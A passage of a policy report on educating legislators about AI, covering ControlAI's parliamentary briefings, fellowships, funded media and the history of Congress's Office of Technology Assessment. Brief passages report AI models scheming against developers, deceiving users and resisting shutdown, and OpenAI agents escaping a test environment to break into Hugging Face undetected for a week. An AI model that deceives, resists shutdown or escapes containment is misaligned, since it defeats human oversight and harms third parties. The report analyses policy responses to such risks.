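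Evidence on contact over several years comes from outside legislatures. In the Issues in Science and Technology article, Crowley and Scott describe a programme called PROSPER, which brought together local leaders from schools, the police and parents' groups to reduce drug use among young people. Researchers tracked more than 400 of these leaders for about five years and measured their knowledge directly. Those in the programme were twice as likely as a control group to identify a measure backed by evidence, and nearly three times as likely to understand how to carry it out properly. But the leaders worked together on one problem for years, whereas legislators deal with many issues and may lose their seats at the next election.

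Crowley and Scott helped design both the congressional service and the email campaign they evaluated. Random assignment limits how much their enthusiasm could have affected the results, but nobody else has repeated either trial at the same scale.

### Would the results hold for AI?

The Brazilian mayors could use what they learned for years. Researchers had been testing reminder letters since the 1990s, and the instructor's figure of 12% was no less accurate by the time the interviewers telephoned. A legislator who relied on a figure for AI's abilities for that long would be badly misinformed. Research on AI policy also dates quickly. On another podcast from the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi calls his study of 181 state AI bills "already dated" because it stops in 2022.

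A single briefing on AI should therefore concentrate on slow-changing topics, such as how developers train models. For faster-changing topics, the congressional service is a better template than the Brazilian session, because an aide can ask again. A similar service for AI would have to answer quickly and withdraw old summaries, which was less important in the child welfare trials.

Disagreement among experts causes a different problem. The instructor in Brazil could present several studies with similar findings, but a service that matched a legislative office with one AI researcher might send someone who considers loss of control the most urgent problem in the field or someone who considers it a distraction. Crowley and Scott write that researchers should prepare for disagreement so that they do not lose policymakers' trust, but their trial did not test how to do this. Zelizer found that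 briefings had the largest effect when the sender and the legislator were similar, and that expert groups with mixed ideologies and party loyalties were trusted sources. Two researchers who disagree about AI risk, and who explain together where their reasoning differs, might therefore serve an office better than either alone.

Party differences could also weaken the effect. The Journalist's Resource reports that an analysis of 25 years of US policy documents found very little overlap between the scientific papers cited by Democratic and Republican congressional committees and think tanks. Zelizer's briefings mainly moved lawmakers who already leaned in favour, even though the bills concerned veterans' scholarships, which do not divide the parties much. The parties have been drifting apart on AI, so accurate briefings might leave lawmakers better informed but further from agreement.

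Nobody had much reason to oppose the information in these trials, either. No industry loses money when a town reminds people to pay their taxes. In AI policy, an aide might hear from an independent researcher that a safety test was too short, then hear from the developer's lobbyist the next day that longer tests would help China. None of the trials included such a reply. It could cancel the briefing's effect on votes, but the briefing would also be more useful to an office that otherwise heard only from the lobbyist. Zelizer expects information to have less influence on prominent subjects because legislators already know more about them. That prediction may not apply to AI, which legislators hear about constantly but many say they do not understand.

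Some lessons about presentation probably do carry over. *Determinants of using children's mental health research in policymaking* cites field experiments in the United States and Britain in which policymakers engaged more with summaries that used data from their own area. Someone briefing a legislator on AI could start with the automated systems that the legislator's state has bought.

A researcher could settle much of this by repeating Zelizer's design with AI bills. ControlAI has already briefed dozens of British parliamentarians, but it did not choose them at random, so no one can tell from its meetings what would have happened without them. Zelizer needed only one legislature because his 75 legislators and 16 bills gave him some 1,200 combinations to compare, and an average state legislature now considers more than 16 AI bills a year. A new trial could include several seriously flawed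 bills instead of one, and let a company's representative brief some of the same legislators. A few months later, the researcher could ask every office what each bill would require a developer to do, and count the right answers as well as the cosponsors.

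## The record of briefings, fellowships and funded media

Philanthropists and campaigners already pay people to brief lawmakers, work in lawmakers' offices, and write articles or make videos about AI risk. They have done this without waiting for a randomised trial on AI. Most information about the results comes from the organisations themselves, which count meetings, signatures, placements and minutes watched.

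### Forty-five minutes with ControlAI

The best-documented programme is ControlAI's in Britain. The group wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, and its staff began briefing UK parliamentarians in late 2024. They started with no contacts in Parliament, emailed members and kept emailing until they got an answer. García Martínez, who leads the work, writes that nobody was ever angry about the reminders and that some people thanked her for them.

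A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two staff members usually attend. García Martínez avoids opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because the listener will ask how, and a campaigner has little authority to answer. Instead she hands over a one-sentence statement from 2023 and the list of people who signed it. The statement calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The parliamentarian reads the names, which include the eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of leading AI companies. Some parliamentarians suspect the companies of exaggerating to attract investment. She replies that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees were willing to give up valuable shares to do the same.

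She then explains what worries these people, including how little developers understand the systems they train. She recommends a video, under two minutes long, about an experiment in which models schemed against their developers. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to show they are safe before the public uses them. She brings newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often ask to keep, and cites a ControlAI and YouGov poll in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems are safe before release. García Martínez then asks the parliamentarian to sign ControlAI's campaign statement and tries to leave with the name of a colleague who might be interested.

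Much of this work is skilled explanation. García Martínez quotes Yudkowsky on inferential distance and tells other briefers to replace jargon with plain descriptions. She wants parliamentarians to be able to repeat the argument in their own words, because constituents and colleagues will ask them why they signed.

García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she had met by mid-May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, but one staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" In a later post, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she adds that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when a model deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to do so.

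The percentage is one campaigner's impression, and she had an incentive to conclude that people needed her briefings. But she heard the questions parliamentarians asked, which are better evidence of what they know than their own ratings of their knowledge.

### What a signature shows

By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had met 70 or more parliamentarians, and about one in three of them had signed the campaign statement. On 5 May 2026, the statement had 125 signatories, according to lgonza and a co-author. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings by then, and about 48.5% of the parliamentarians it met who were not already supporters signed after a meeting.

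The rate may have risen because the staff improved their explanation, or because a parliamentarian in 2026 could see that 100 colleagues had already signed. Some people sign months after a meeting, so an early count misses them.

The 48.5% rate excludes anyone who signed without a meeting or before their meeting started. If each of the 160 meetings was with a different parliamentarian, that rate would produce about 78 signatures. The other 47 signatories, more than a third of the total, must have been persuaded by something other than the 45-minute explanation. ControlAI attributes only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents, so most of the 47 were probably recruited by colleagues or signed in reply to other emails.

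Anyone can check the public signatures, but only ControlAI knows who declined. Andrea (2026), also of ControlAI, writes that the group contacted every UK lawmaker. Westminster and the devolved legislatures have roughly 1,700 members between them, so about nine in ten had not had a meeting by May 2026. Those who met for 45 minutes were probably more curious or worried about AI than those who ignored the emails, so ControlAI should not expect half of the rest to sign.

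In their post, lgonza and a co-author write that ControlAI has reached 8.9% of all parliamentarians. They seem to have divided all 125 signatories, including the 32 from devolved legislatures, by the membership of Westminster alone. Adding the members of the devolved legislatures to the denominator gives about 7%.

The text of the statement gives reason to doubt García Martínez's view that a public stance is a sign that the signatory understands the issue. The first sentence is a report that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called extinction from AI a global priority, which is true whatever the signatory believes. In the last, signatories ask the government to keep Labour's 2024 manifesto promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. Only the claim that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" commits the signatory to a view of the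 danger. A Labour MP could sign in good conscience without knowing why a model might resist shutdown. Refusing to sign doesn't show a lack of understanding either, since an MP might understand the argument and disagree with it.

Her account of how support grew is another reason for doubt. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and members found it easier to join when people they trusted had done so. Following a trusted colleague is sensible when you have no time to study a subject, but it makes the later signatures weaker evidence that the signers had learned about it.

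ControlAI's briefings are advocacy, and García Martínez calls them that. She tells other briefers to be honest about how certain they are, admit when a question is outside their expertise, and give every party the same message. ControlAI still selects the content to support the request at the end of the briefing. The 2023 statement shows that many eminent people are worried, but it doesn't show how many others are unworried. García Martínez also asserts that nobody can develop superintelligence safely or controllably, which many researchers dispute. ControlAI now argues for a ban on superintelligence, but the 125 signed a call for regulation, so they may not all support a ban.

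### Eight other campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures in 16 months is a lot, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient they had found.

Four of the eight campaigns are hard to compare with ControlAI's. One collected pledges from voters and another from local councillors. The Conservative Environment Network and the anti-poverty group Results UK built up loose groups of sympathetic parliamentarians over 15 and 40 years respectively. The other four sought individual MPs' support for a particular position, as ControlAI does. The last column below shows the number of MPs per month.

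| Campaign | Support gathered | Time | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs, who signed a parliamentary motion | 3.5 years | about 10 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the European Union | 87 MPs | about 12 months | about 7 |
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months | about 3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians, 192 of them MPs | about 5.5 years | about 3 |
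| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against climate targets | about 50 MPs | about 3 years | about 1 |

Among MPs alone, ControlAI recruited supporters about as fast as Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. The 16 months run from December 2024, but García Martínez says she began briefing parliamentarians and asking for their support in September 2024. Counting from September lowers ControlAI's rate by a fifth.

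ControlAI had fewer advantages than the People's Pledge or the Big Ask. About three of its staff worked on the UK Parliament, and few members had heard of its subject. The People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman, gained Boris Johnson's support within ten days, and campaigned on a question that had divided British politics for decades. The Big Ask had well over 100 staff and about 200,000 people writing to their MPs, and it asked MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, which commits them to very little. ControlAI's record is impressive for a small group with an unfamiliar message, but the figures do not show that it was unusually fast.

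The comparison also comes from ControlAI's declared allies, and ControlAI supplied much of the data about itself. They call ControlAI one of the most cost-effective options for donors, but their table compares campaigns by staff numbers, not money spent.

Signatures matter less than what the signatories do next. Within 18 months of The Big Ask's launch, the government had included a climate bill in its programme, and the bill became law in 2008. At about the same stage, ControlAI's campaign had led to two debates in the House of Lords. Alex Sobel MP, one of the campaign's supporters, had also tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not yet considered it as of May 2026.

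ControlAI is repeating the method abroad. One employee in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 offices over a similar period.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, a similar group in Washington, held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years. It also ran eight briefings for more than 150 aides, and an event where researchers demonstrated dangerous uses of AI to members of Congress and their staff. It drafted a law that would have required licences for the most powerful systems. The group closed in 2025, when its money ran out.

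The centre's staff found the same gaps in knowledge as García Martínez. She quotes a post by the centre's director, who writes as Mass_Driver, about a member of Congress who did not know that people cannot simply look inside a language model and read how it works. Another office asked the director for material explaining what a data centre is.

On three occasions, congressional offices accepted the centre's changes to their draft bills, including one that protected the funding of safety officials. But a former employee who wrote about the closure acknowledged that nobody really knows how much effect the centre had.

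According to the same account, the centre was to blame for some of the failure. It hired too quickly, put people in the wrong jobs, lacked technical expertise and could not settle on a direction, and two of its founding team left early. Another criticism in the account is that funders asked too much of advocacy groups. Funders worried that a clumsy group could turn AI safety into a party issue, help to pass a bad law that would be hard to repeal, or take up time that aides would otherwise give to a better group. People who have lost their funding have an obvious motive to criticise funders, and the risks that worried funders are real. A funder cannot easily tell from outside whether a group is running them.

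ControlAI might have survived because its staff are better at the work. It may also help that they ask for signatures, which donors can count. The centre's amendments may have done more for safety than several signatures would, but it is hard to show donors the value of a better clause in a bill that never passes. If donors reward what is easiest to count, they will tend to fund petitions.

### Technologists in Congress

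Fellowships pay a specialist to work in an office for months, while a visitor who gives a briefing leaves after an hour. An aide can therefore ask the fellow about a new result on the day it appears. The Horizon Fellowship, the best-known one for AI, places people in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the fellowship's terms for 2027. Fellows train part-time for three months, in subjects such as how the government works and how to write a memo. Horizon then introduces them to possible hosts, and nearly all find a place. Junior fellows, who may work only in think tanks, receive a salary of $78,000. Ordinary fellows receive $130,000 and senior fellows at least $190,000. With allowances for benefits and training, an ordinary fellow costs about $150,000 a year, excluding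 the programme's staff and office costs.

Horizon has more than 100 current and former fellows, and over 90% of those who have finished went on to full-time jobs in policy or government. This figure doesn't show how much the fellowship helped, because people who apply for a policy fellowship usually want a policy career already. If, for example, 60% of the applicants who narrowly missed a place also found such jobs, the fellowship would have changed the careers of only about 30% of its fellows. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, interviewed fellows for an early assessment, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Every fellow it interviewed credited Horizon with affecting their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge still considered it too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

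TechCongress, which began in 2015, places technologists only in Congress. It reported in *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) that 35 of its 130 fellows, or 27%, had become full-time congressional staff. This does not show that TechCongress is less successful than Horizon, because Horizon's 90% includes jobs in agencies and think tanks. The 27% is more useful to someone who wants Congress to keep its expertise.

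Not all of these people know much about AI. Khan (2026) writes in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that TechCongress at first took only people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but has since accepted journalists, economists and geneticists, and in 2026 sought specialists in climate, space and criminal justice. Congress may need all of these people, but TechCongress placed only 15 fellows in January 2026. Even if each had been an AI specialist working for a different member, they would have reached fewer than 3% of the 535 members of Congress.

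Other programmes train existing congressional staff. The Foundation for American Innovation runs an AI policy fellowship for mid-career conservative staff. According to Transformer, the foundation also helps sponsor a network for more senior officials, with dinners, expert talks and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Stanford HAI runs an annual boot camp for congressional aides. Training is cheaper per person than a fellowship, and the aides already know how Congress works. But a few days of training won't make them specialists, and the companies choose what to show visitors on the San Francisco trips.

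None of the figures for these programmes measures what lawmakers learned. A fellow could find a good job and stay in government for years even if the lawmaker she worked for learned nothing about AI.

### Who pays the fellows

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in important congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, which got most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics quoted in Fortune (2023) mainly feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain the companies immediately.

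The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes a critic who accused the AI industry of putting its own staff into Congress to write the rules. Horizon replied that the fellowship does not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their views. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican offices and six with Democratic ones. TechCongress (2026) says it divides its fellows equally between the parties.

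The critic's description fits some other fellows better. In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed AI fellows in Congress with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, all of which had money at stake in the rules. Moskovitz's interest was less direct, though he owned part of Anthropic. In 2025 he transferred his share, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving the same year.

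Party balance does not answer the critics' main point. Fifteen fellows split almost evenly between Republicans and Democrats could all think that loss of control is the gravest danger from AI, because people who think so are more likely to apply. Horizon's hosts have some protection because they choose their fellows and direct their work. But a member who cannot judge technical advice will find it hard to notice which subjects a fellow raises or omits.

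Hoes and Gilardi's experiments provide some evidence that, among the public, talk of long-term risk does not crowd out attention to present harms. A congressional office is different because one person may decide which AI bills the member sees. Testing whether fellows bias an office toward long-term risk would require comparing the subjects of memos and hearings in offices with and without fellows.

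Kevin Kosar, of the American Enterprise Institute, considers privately funded fellowships broadly good, especially when technical people stay in government afterwards. But in comments to Transformer, he questions why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". If Congress paid for these posts, donors would no longer fund them, though the fellows would still have their own opinions.

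### Paying for journalism and video

The same question about donors applies to journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose funders have included Open Philanthropy, pays for early-career reporters to work in newsrooms and publishes Transformer. In a headline, the Washington Examiner accuses technology donors of funding a media fellowship to influence coverage of "their pet issue". Editors at the host newsroom can correct a story or refuse to publish it, so fellows get more supervision than bloggers do. But even accurate stories can give readers a distorted picture if grants make one subject much cheaper to cover than another. Newsrooms can help by telling readers who paid for the reporter.

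Video has attracted a more ambitious attempt at measurement. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, took their inspiration from GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do with each dollar. They wanted a similar figure for YouTube channels about AI safety:

value = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching, and the others are judgements. The audience score is 1 for an average person and higher for influential people, up to perhaps a billion if the only viewer is the president of the United States. Fidelity combines how important a message is with how well the video conveys it, compared with the videos of Robert Miles, an early and respected AI safety YouTuber. Alignment runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the message matches what the donor wants people to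 hear. Dividing the result by the cost gives quality-adjusted viewer minutes per dollar.

Suppose a 12-minute video costs $100,000 and gets a million views, and the average viewer watches a third of it. Viewers watch four million minutes in total, or 40 per dollar. If the donor gives the audience a score of 4 and the other two factors a score of 1, the result is 160.

Abramovitch and Chen estimated that good channels produce 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. They calculated that a dollar could instead pay someone on the average global income to watch for 10 minutes, or buy about 8 minutes of promoted viewing on YouTube, but those minutes are unadjusted. Without the adjustment, the example video's advantage over paid viewers falls from 16 times to four times.

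The data were also unreliable. One creator commented that his short videos should score 389 instead of 18, because the estimate had understated his viewing time roughly tenfold and used costs of $24,000 instead of $8,000. Abramovitch replied that unpaid work should count too and that the cost should be $26,000. With the creator's viewing figures and Abramovitch's costs, the score would be about 120, nearly seven times the published one. The creator also pointed out that the estimate credited one podcast with its publisher's channel-wide total of 17 million views, when the podcast itself had about a million.

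The alignment score makes this a measure of advocacy. A donor who wants AI development to pause would give a low score to a video that fairly presented the arguments for and against a pause, however well viewers understood it, while another donor could give it a high score. Assessing translation would mean dropping the alignment score and finding out what viewers learned. As Percy pointed out in another comment, YouTube's data cover cost and watching time but not whether anyone understood or changed their mind.

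Abramovitch and Chen presented their work as a first attempt and did not expect it to change funding much. Mox soon used a similar figure to advertise a three-month fellowship for 20 new video makers, claiming that each dollar spent on AI safety video buys about 120 minutes of viewing. It called this an opportunity for "attention arbitrage". An average across existing channels is a poor forecast for beginners, since most new channels never find an audience. ControlAI worked on 14 videos with creators who together have more than 20 million subscribers, but that total is not a count of viewers, because many subscribers never watch a particular video.

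### When the news does the teaching

Lawmakers also learn about AI from events. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, and politicians responded within days.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | ControlAI begins briefing UK parliamentarians |
| May 2025 | About a third of the 70 or more it has met have signed |
| January 2026 | The House of Lords discusses superintelligence in two debates |
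| 18 March 2026 | MPs table the amendment on emergency shutdown |
| 5 May 2026 | The campaign has 125 signatories |
| July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 23 July 2026 | Two members of the US House announce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 30 July 2026 | The campaign has "more than 125" supporters |
| September 2026 | A US senator plans an inquiry into OpenAI, another arranges a closed briefing on AI's dangers, and three more negotiate a safety bill |

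Most of the recorded success of ControlAI's British campaign came before the incident, so the incident cannot explain it. Other developments may have helped. García Martínez mentions the visible speed of AI's progress and the sexualised deepfakes that made some parliamentarians doubt that existing law was adequate.

The incident had not obviously increased the number of signatures by the end of July. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, gives the total as "more than 125", barely changed from May. But he was writing only about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, when Parliament is usually in or near its summer recess, and he may have used an old figure. Luciana Berger, the member of the Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, told him she could not believe how far she had to scroll to find reports of the attack, which suggests that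 even a dramatic event needs someone to draw attention to it.

In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) lists ControlAI among the bill's supporters. ControlAI had been briefing Congress for months, so its briefings might seem to have helped prompt the bill, along with the OpenAI incident.

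But Lieu, one of the bill's two sponsors, didn't need either of them to tell him about the danger. When ControlAI began its campaign, he was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, according to lgonza and the co-author. California's legislature had also already passed a bill with a kill switch in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that advocates often prepare a solution and wait for a problem that will make others listen. Lieu's bill, announced days after OpenAI's disclosure, seems to fit this pattern.

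When an outcome needs both a prepared proposal and a crisis, it may be impossible to divide the credit between them. Suppose a bill has a 60% chance of being introduced if advocates have prepared the ground and an incident then occurs, but only a 5% chance if either is missing. Removing either the advocates or the incident lowers the chance by 55 points. Crediting each with the full difference gives a total of 110 points for a bill that had a 60% chance. A donor who reads only the advocates' report will see their 55 points and may forget that they depended on the incident also happening.

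By September, Congress had even more reasons to focus on AI. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack for a planned Senate investigation. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a closed briefing for members of both parties with Geoffrey Hinton, the campaigner Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped to investigate the attack. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill, but people close to the talks said the senators' main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. OpenAI was also lobbying Congress for mandatory safety rules that week.

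Lawmakers can also draw the wrong lesson from an event. According to Ahmed, OpenAI's agent had reportedly been outside its test area for a week before the company realised. A kill switch would have been no use during that week, because nobody at OpenAI knew the agent had got out. Lieu's bill would also make companies report certain incidents and keep records of them, but companies can report only the incidents they notice. A legislator who had heard only that an AI escaped might think a kill switch solves the problem, and would need someone to explain why monitoring matters as much.

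## Public bodies that advise lawmakers on technology

From 1972 to 1995, the US Congress had its own office to explain new technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It carried out technology assessment, the systematic study of a technology's likely effects and of what lawmakers could do about them. Taxpayers funded the OTA, so unlike many of today's AI fellows, it did not depend on donors, but Congress still closed it. Several other countries kept similar offices, and since 2023 governments have also supported international reviews of the evidence on AI.

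### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Before OTA existed, Congress got much of its technical advice from the executive branch, whose spending it was supposed to check. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) quotes Senator Edward Bartlett's 1963 complaint that committees relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money" if Congress approved a programme. Committees that take advice on AI bills from AI companies are also relying on advisers with a stake in the decision.

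Any committee chair could ask OTA for a study, either on their own initiative or at the request of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. OTA's board could also order a study, and the director could start one after consulting the board. Other members of Congress had no right to request one.

The board had twelve voting members, six from each chamber and six from each party. It appointed the director and set OTA's policies. Transformer reports that it also approved OTA's studies. An encyclopedia entry, *Office of Technology Assessment*, says that when a director named Peterson tried to set a broad agenda of his own, the board resented it, and he lasted barely a year. His successor, John Gibbons, went back to answering committees' requests.

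The board could also subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, which required support from both parties because each held six votes. This power would be useful with AI companies, which keep much of what they know about their models private. But the law barred OTA from operating laboratories or test facilities, so it could have examined a developer's safety tests but probably not run its own.

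In its last decade, OTA could employ at most 143 permanent staff, too few to cover every technology, so it hired outside specialists for each study. Its assessments set out Congress's options and their likely effects without recommending one, which is close to what Pielke means by an honest broker. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2006 that the National Academies, which advise the government on science, could not fill this role because they usually try to agree on what Congress should do, and many members of Congress do not want to be told what to do.

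OTA produced about 750 publications in 23 years, or about 33 a year. The total includes background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings, so the number of full assessments was lower. OTA's budget for 1995 was $21.3 million, though Representative Henry Hyde used the more familiar figure of $22 million in the debate on closing it. Transformer estimates that $22 million then is worth about $45 million today.

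### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 and promised a smaller government. The Senate Republican Policy Committee wanted to close the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and thought Congress's research service could probably take over many of its duties, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. Representative Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, told colleagues that several agencies were producing very similar studies, though he admitted OTA had done a good job.

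Senator Daniel Inouye replied that the other agencies did different work. The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO) employed auditors and accountants, and the Congressional Research Service was busy with members' requests. Hyde supported a compromise that would have moved OTA's work to the research service and cut 50 of OTA's 190 jobs and about a third of its budget. Senate appropriators thought the merger would harm the research service, and it never happened.

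Both critics and supporters complained that OTA was slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that its reports too often "came well after the decisions had been made". A full study could take 18 months or more. Unfinished bills die at the end of each two-year Congress, so a committee chair who requested a study six months in might receive it just as the relevant bill expired. OTA's defenders pointed out that it also gave briefings, testimony and informal advice while a study was under way. Representative Rush Holt said in 2006 that many of the reports were still useful, and a report that missed one bill could still inform a later one.

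Some Republicans also thought OTA was biased. The dispute centred on its work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of putting the political goal of discrediting the initiative ahead of balanced analysis, though it praised OTA's independence and quality control in the same paper. Three reviewers chosen by OTA's director defended the study. Holt later said OTA could see that the technology would not work as claimed and reported this.

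A balanced board could not remove the suspicion of bias. Committee chairs come from the majority party, and Democrats controlled the House until OTA's final year, so House Republicans had little power to decide what it studied. Even a correct finding can help one side. If a public office concluded today that a company's safety tests were inadequate, opponents of AI regulation would have a motive to call the office biased, whether or not its conclusion was right.

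OTA closed on 29 September 1995, according to its own archive, *The OTA Legacy*. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so in principle it could restart the office by funding it.

### The Government Accountability Office takes over

After the closure, Congress briefly commissioned more studies from the National Academies, but the number then fell back to its earlier level. In 2001 Congress told GAO to try a technology assessment, and GAO studied the use of biometrics, such as fingerprint and face recognition, at US borders. By April 2020 GAO had published only 16 assessments.

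GAO set up a science and technology team of 49 people in January 2019. The team has since more than doubled in size, and GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected that it would reach 175 people that year, more than OTA's old limit on permanent staff. The team also has other duties, such as auditing federal science programmes. It may not keep growing. In April 2026 GAO's acting head, Williams Brown, told senators in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) that the agency as a whole would have about 10% fewer staff in 2027 than in late 2024.

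The team has tried to avoid OTA's slowness. GAO says the team produces two-page summaries in about three months and can answer some questions within 24 hours. It gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024. It published two full assessments of generative AI that year, at least 13 months after ChatGPT came out, but it had released a two-page summary in June 2023.

GAO has written less about the gravest risks from AI. In October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Needs Foresight on Future AI Risks* urged Congress to have GAO study catastrophic risks from AI. It noted that a 2019 GAO article had called AI with broad reasoning abilities highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. Williams Brown lists GAO's assessments since 2019, including those still under way. They cover how developers train generative AI, its commercial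 uses and its effects on people and the environment, as well as AI in medicine and disaster forecasting. None of the titles mentions loss of control or catastrophe, though the assessments may cover more than their titles suggest. In May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, GAO began a study of how attackers and defenders use AI, according to EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity*, an entry in a database of parliamentary technology studies.

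Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA. Other critics cited by the Congressional Research Service say GAO has a culture of auditing and offers fewer policy options than OTA did. In 2019, the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that advises governments, found gaps in Congress's technical support. GAO believes it has substantially closed them, but this is its judgement of its own work, based mostly on what the team has produced. It does not show whether members of Congress understood or used that work.

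The academy had also found that Congress was losing the staff it needed to use advice. The number of committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015. The academy therefore recommended more support from existing agencies and a new office to help Congress hire technical advisers and understand the advice it received. Takano (2024), a Democratic congressman who wants to revive OTA, told House appropriators that only the existing agencies had been strengthened. In 2019, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center reached a conclusion similar to the academy's. They called Congress "one of the most advised bodies in the world" and said its main problem was absorbing advice.

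### What a revived office might cost

In 2019 the House voted $6 million to restart OTA, but the final budget left the money out. Mark Takano and colleagues have introduced several bills since then. The latest, from 29 October 2026, would rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology and change how it worked. The table lists the bill's main provisions, as described in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, beside the complaints about OTA.

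| Complaint about OTA | What the 2026 bill would do |
|---|---|
| Its reports came too late | Require answers to requests for technical help within 14 days |
| It served a small group of senior members | Let any member ask for technical help without the board's approval |
| It favoured the majority party | Tell the board to balance full studies between the parties' requests where practicable, and publish the figures each year |
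| It duplicated other agencies' work | Make it coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service |

These answers are sensible, but a full assessment takes longer than two weeks. A two-week deadline would help most with questions that a specialist can answer from existing evidence, such as whether a definition in a draft AI bill would cover the models the bill's author has in mind.

The bill has a Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, but specifies no funding. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* puts the most recent funding request at $6 million. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, who has argued for reviving the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million a year.

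GAO's spending gives a rough idea of what those sums would buy. In the 2025 financial year it spent about $924 million and had 3,556 full-time posts, or about $260,000 per post including buildings and computers. At that rate, $6 million would pay for 23 people and $100 million for about 385, twice as many as OTA had when it closed. Graves may have in mind a larger office than OTA, since he says it would need to suit a Congress that relies less on committees than it did in the 1990s. AI specialists also cost more than most auditors. Graves supports the idea, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the price.

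Kosar points out that Congress could easily afford such an office, because its own budget is a tiny part of federal spending. The obstacle is that voters often think Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for more. Rivalry between committees may matter less. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own territory, but an advisory office would not take bills away from them.

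### Offices in Germany and Britain

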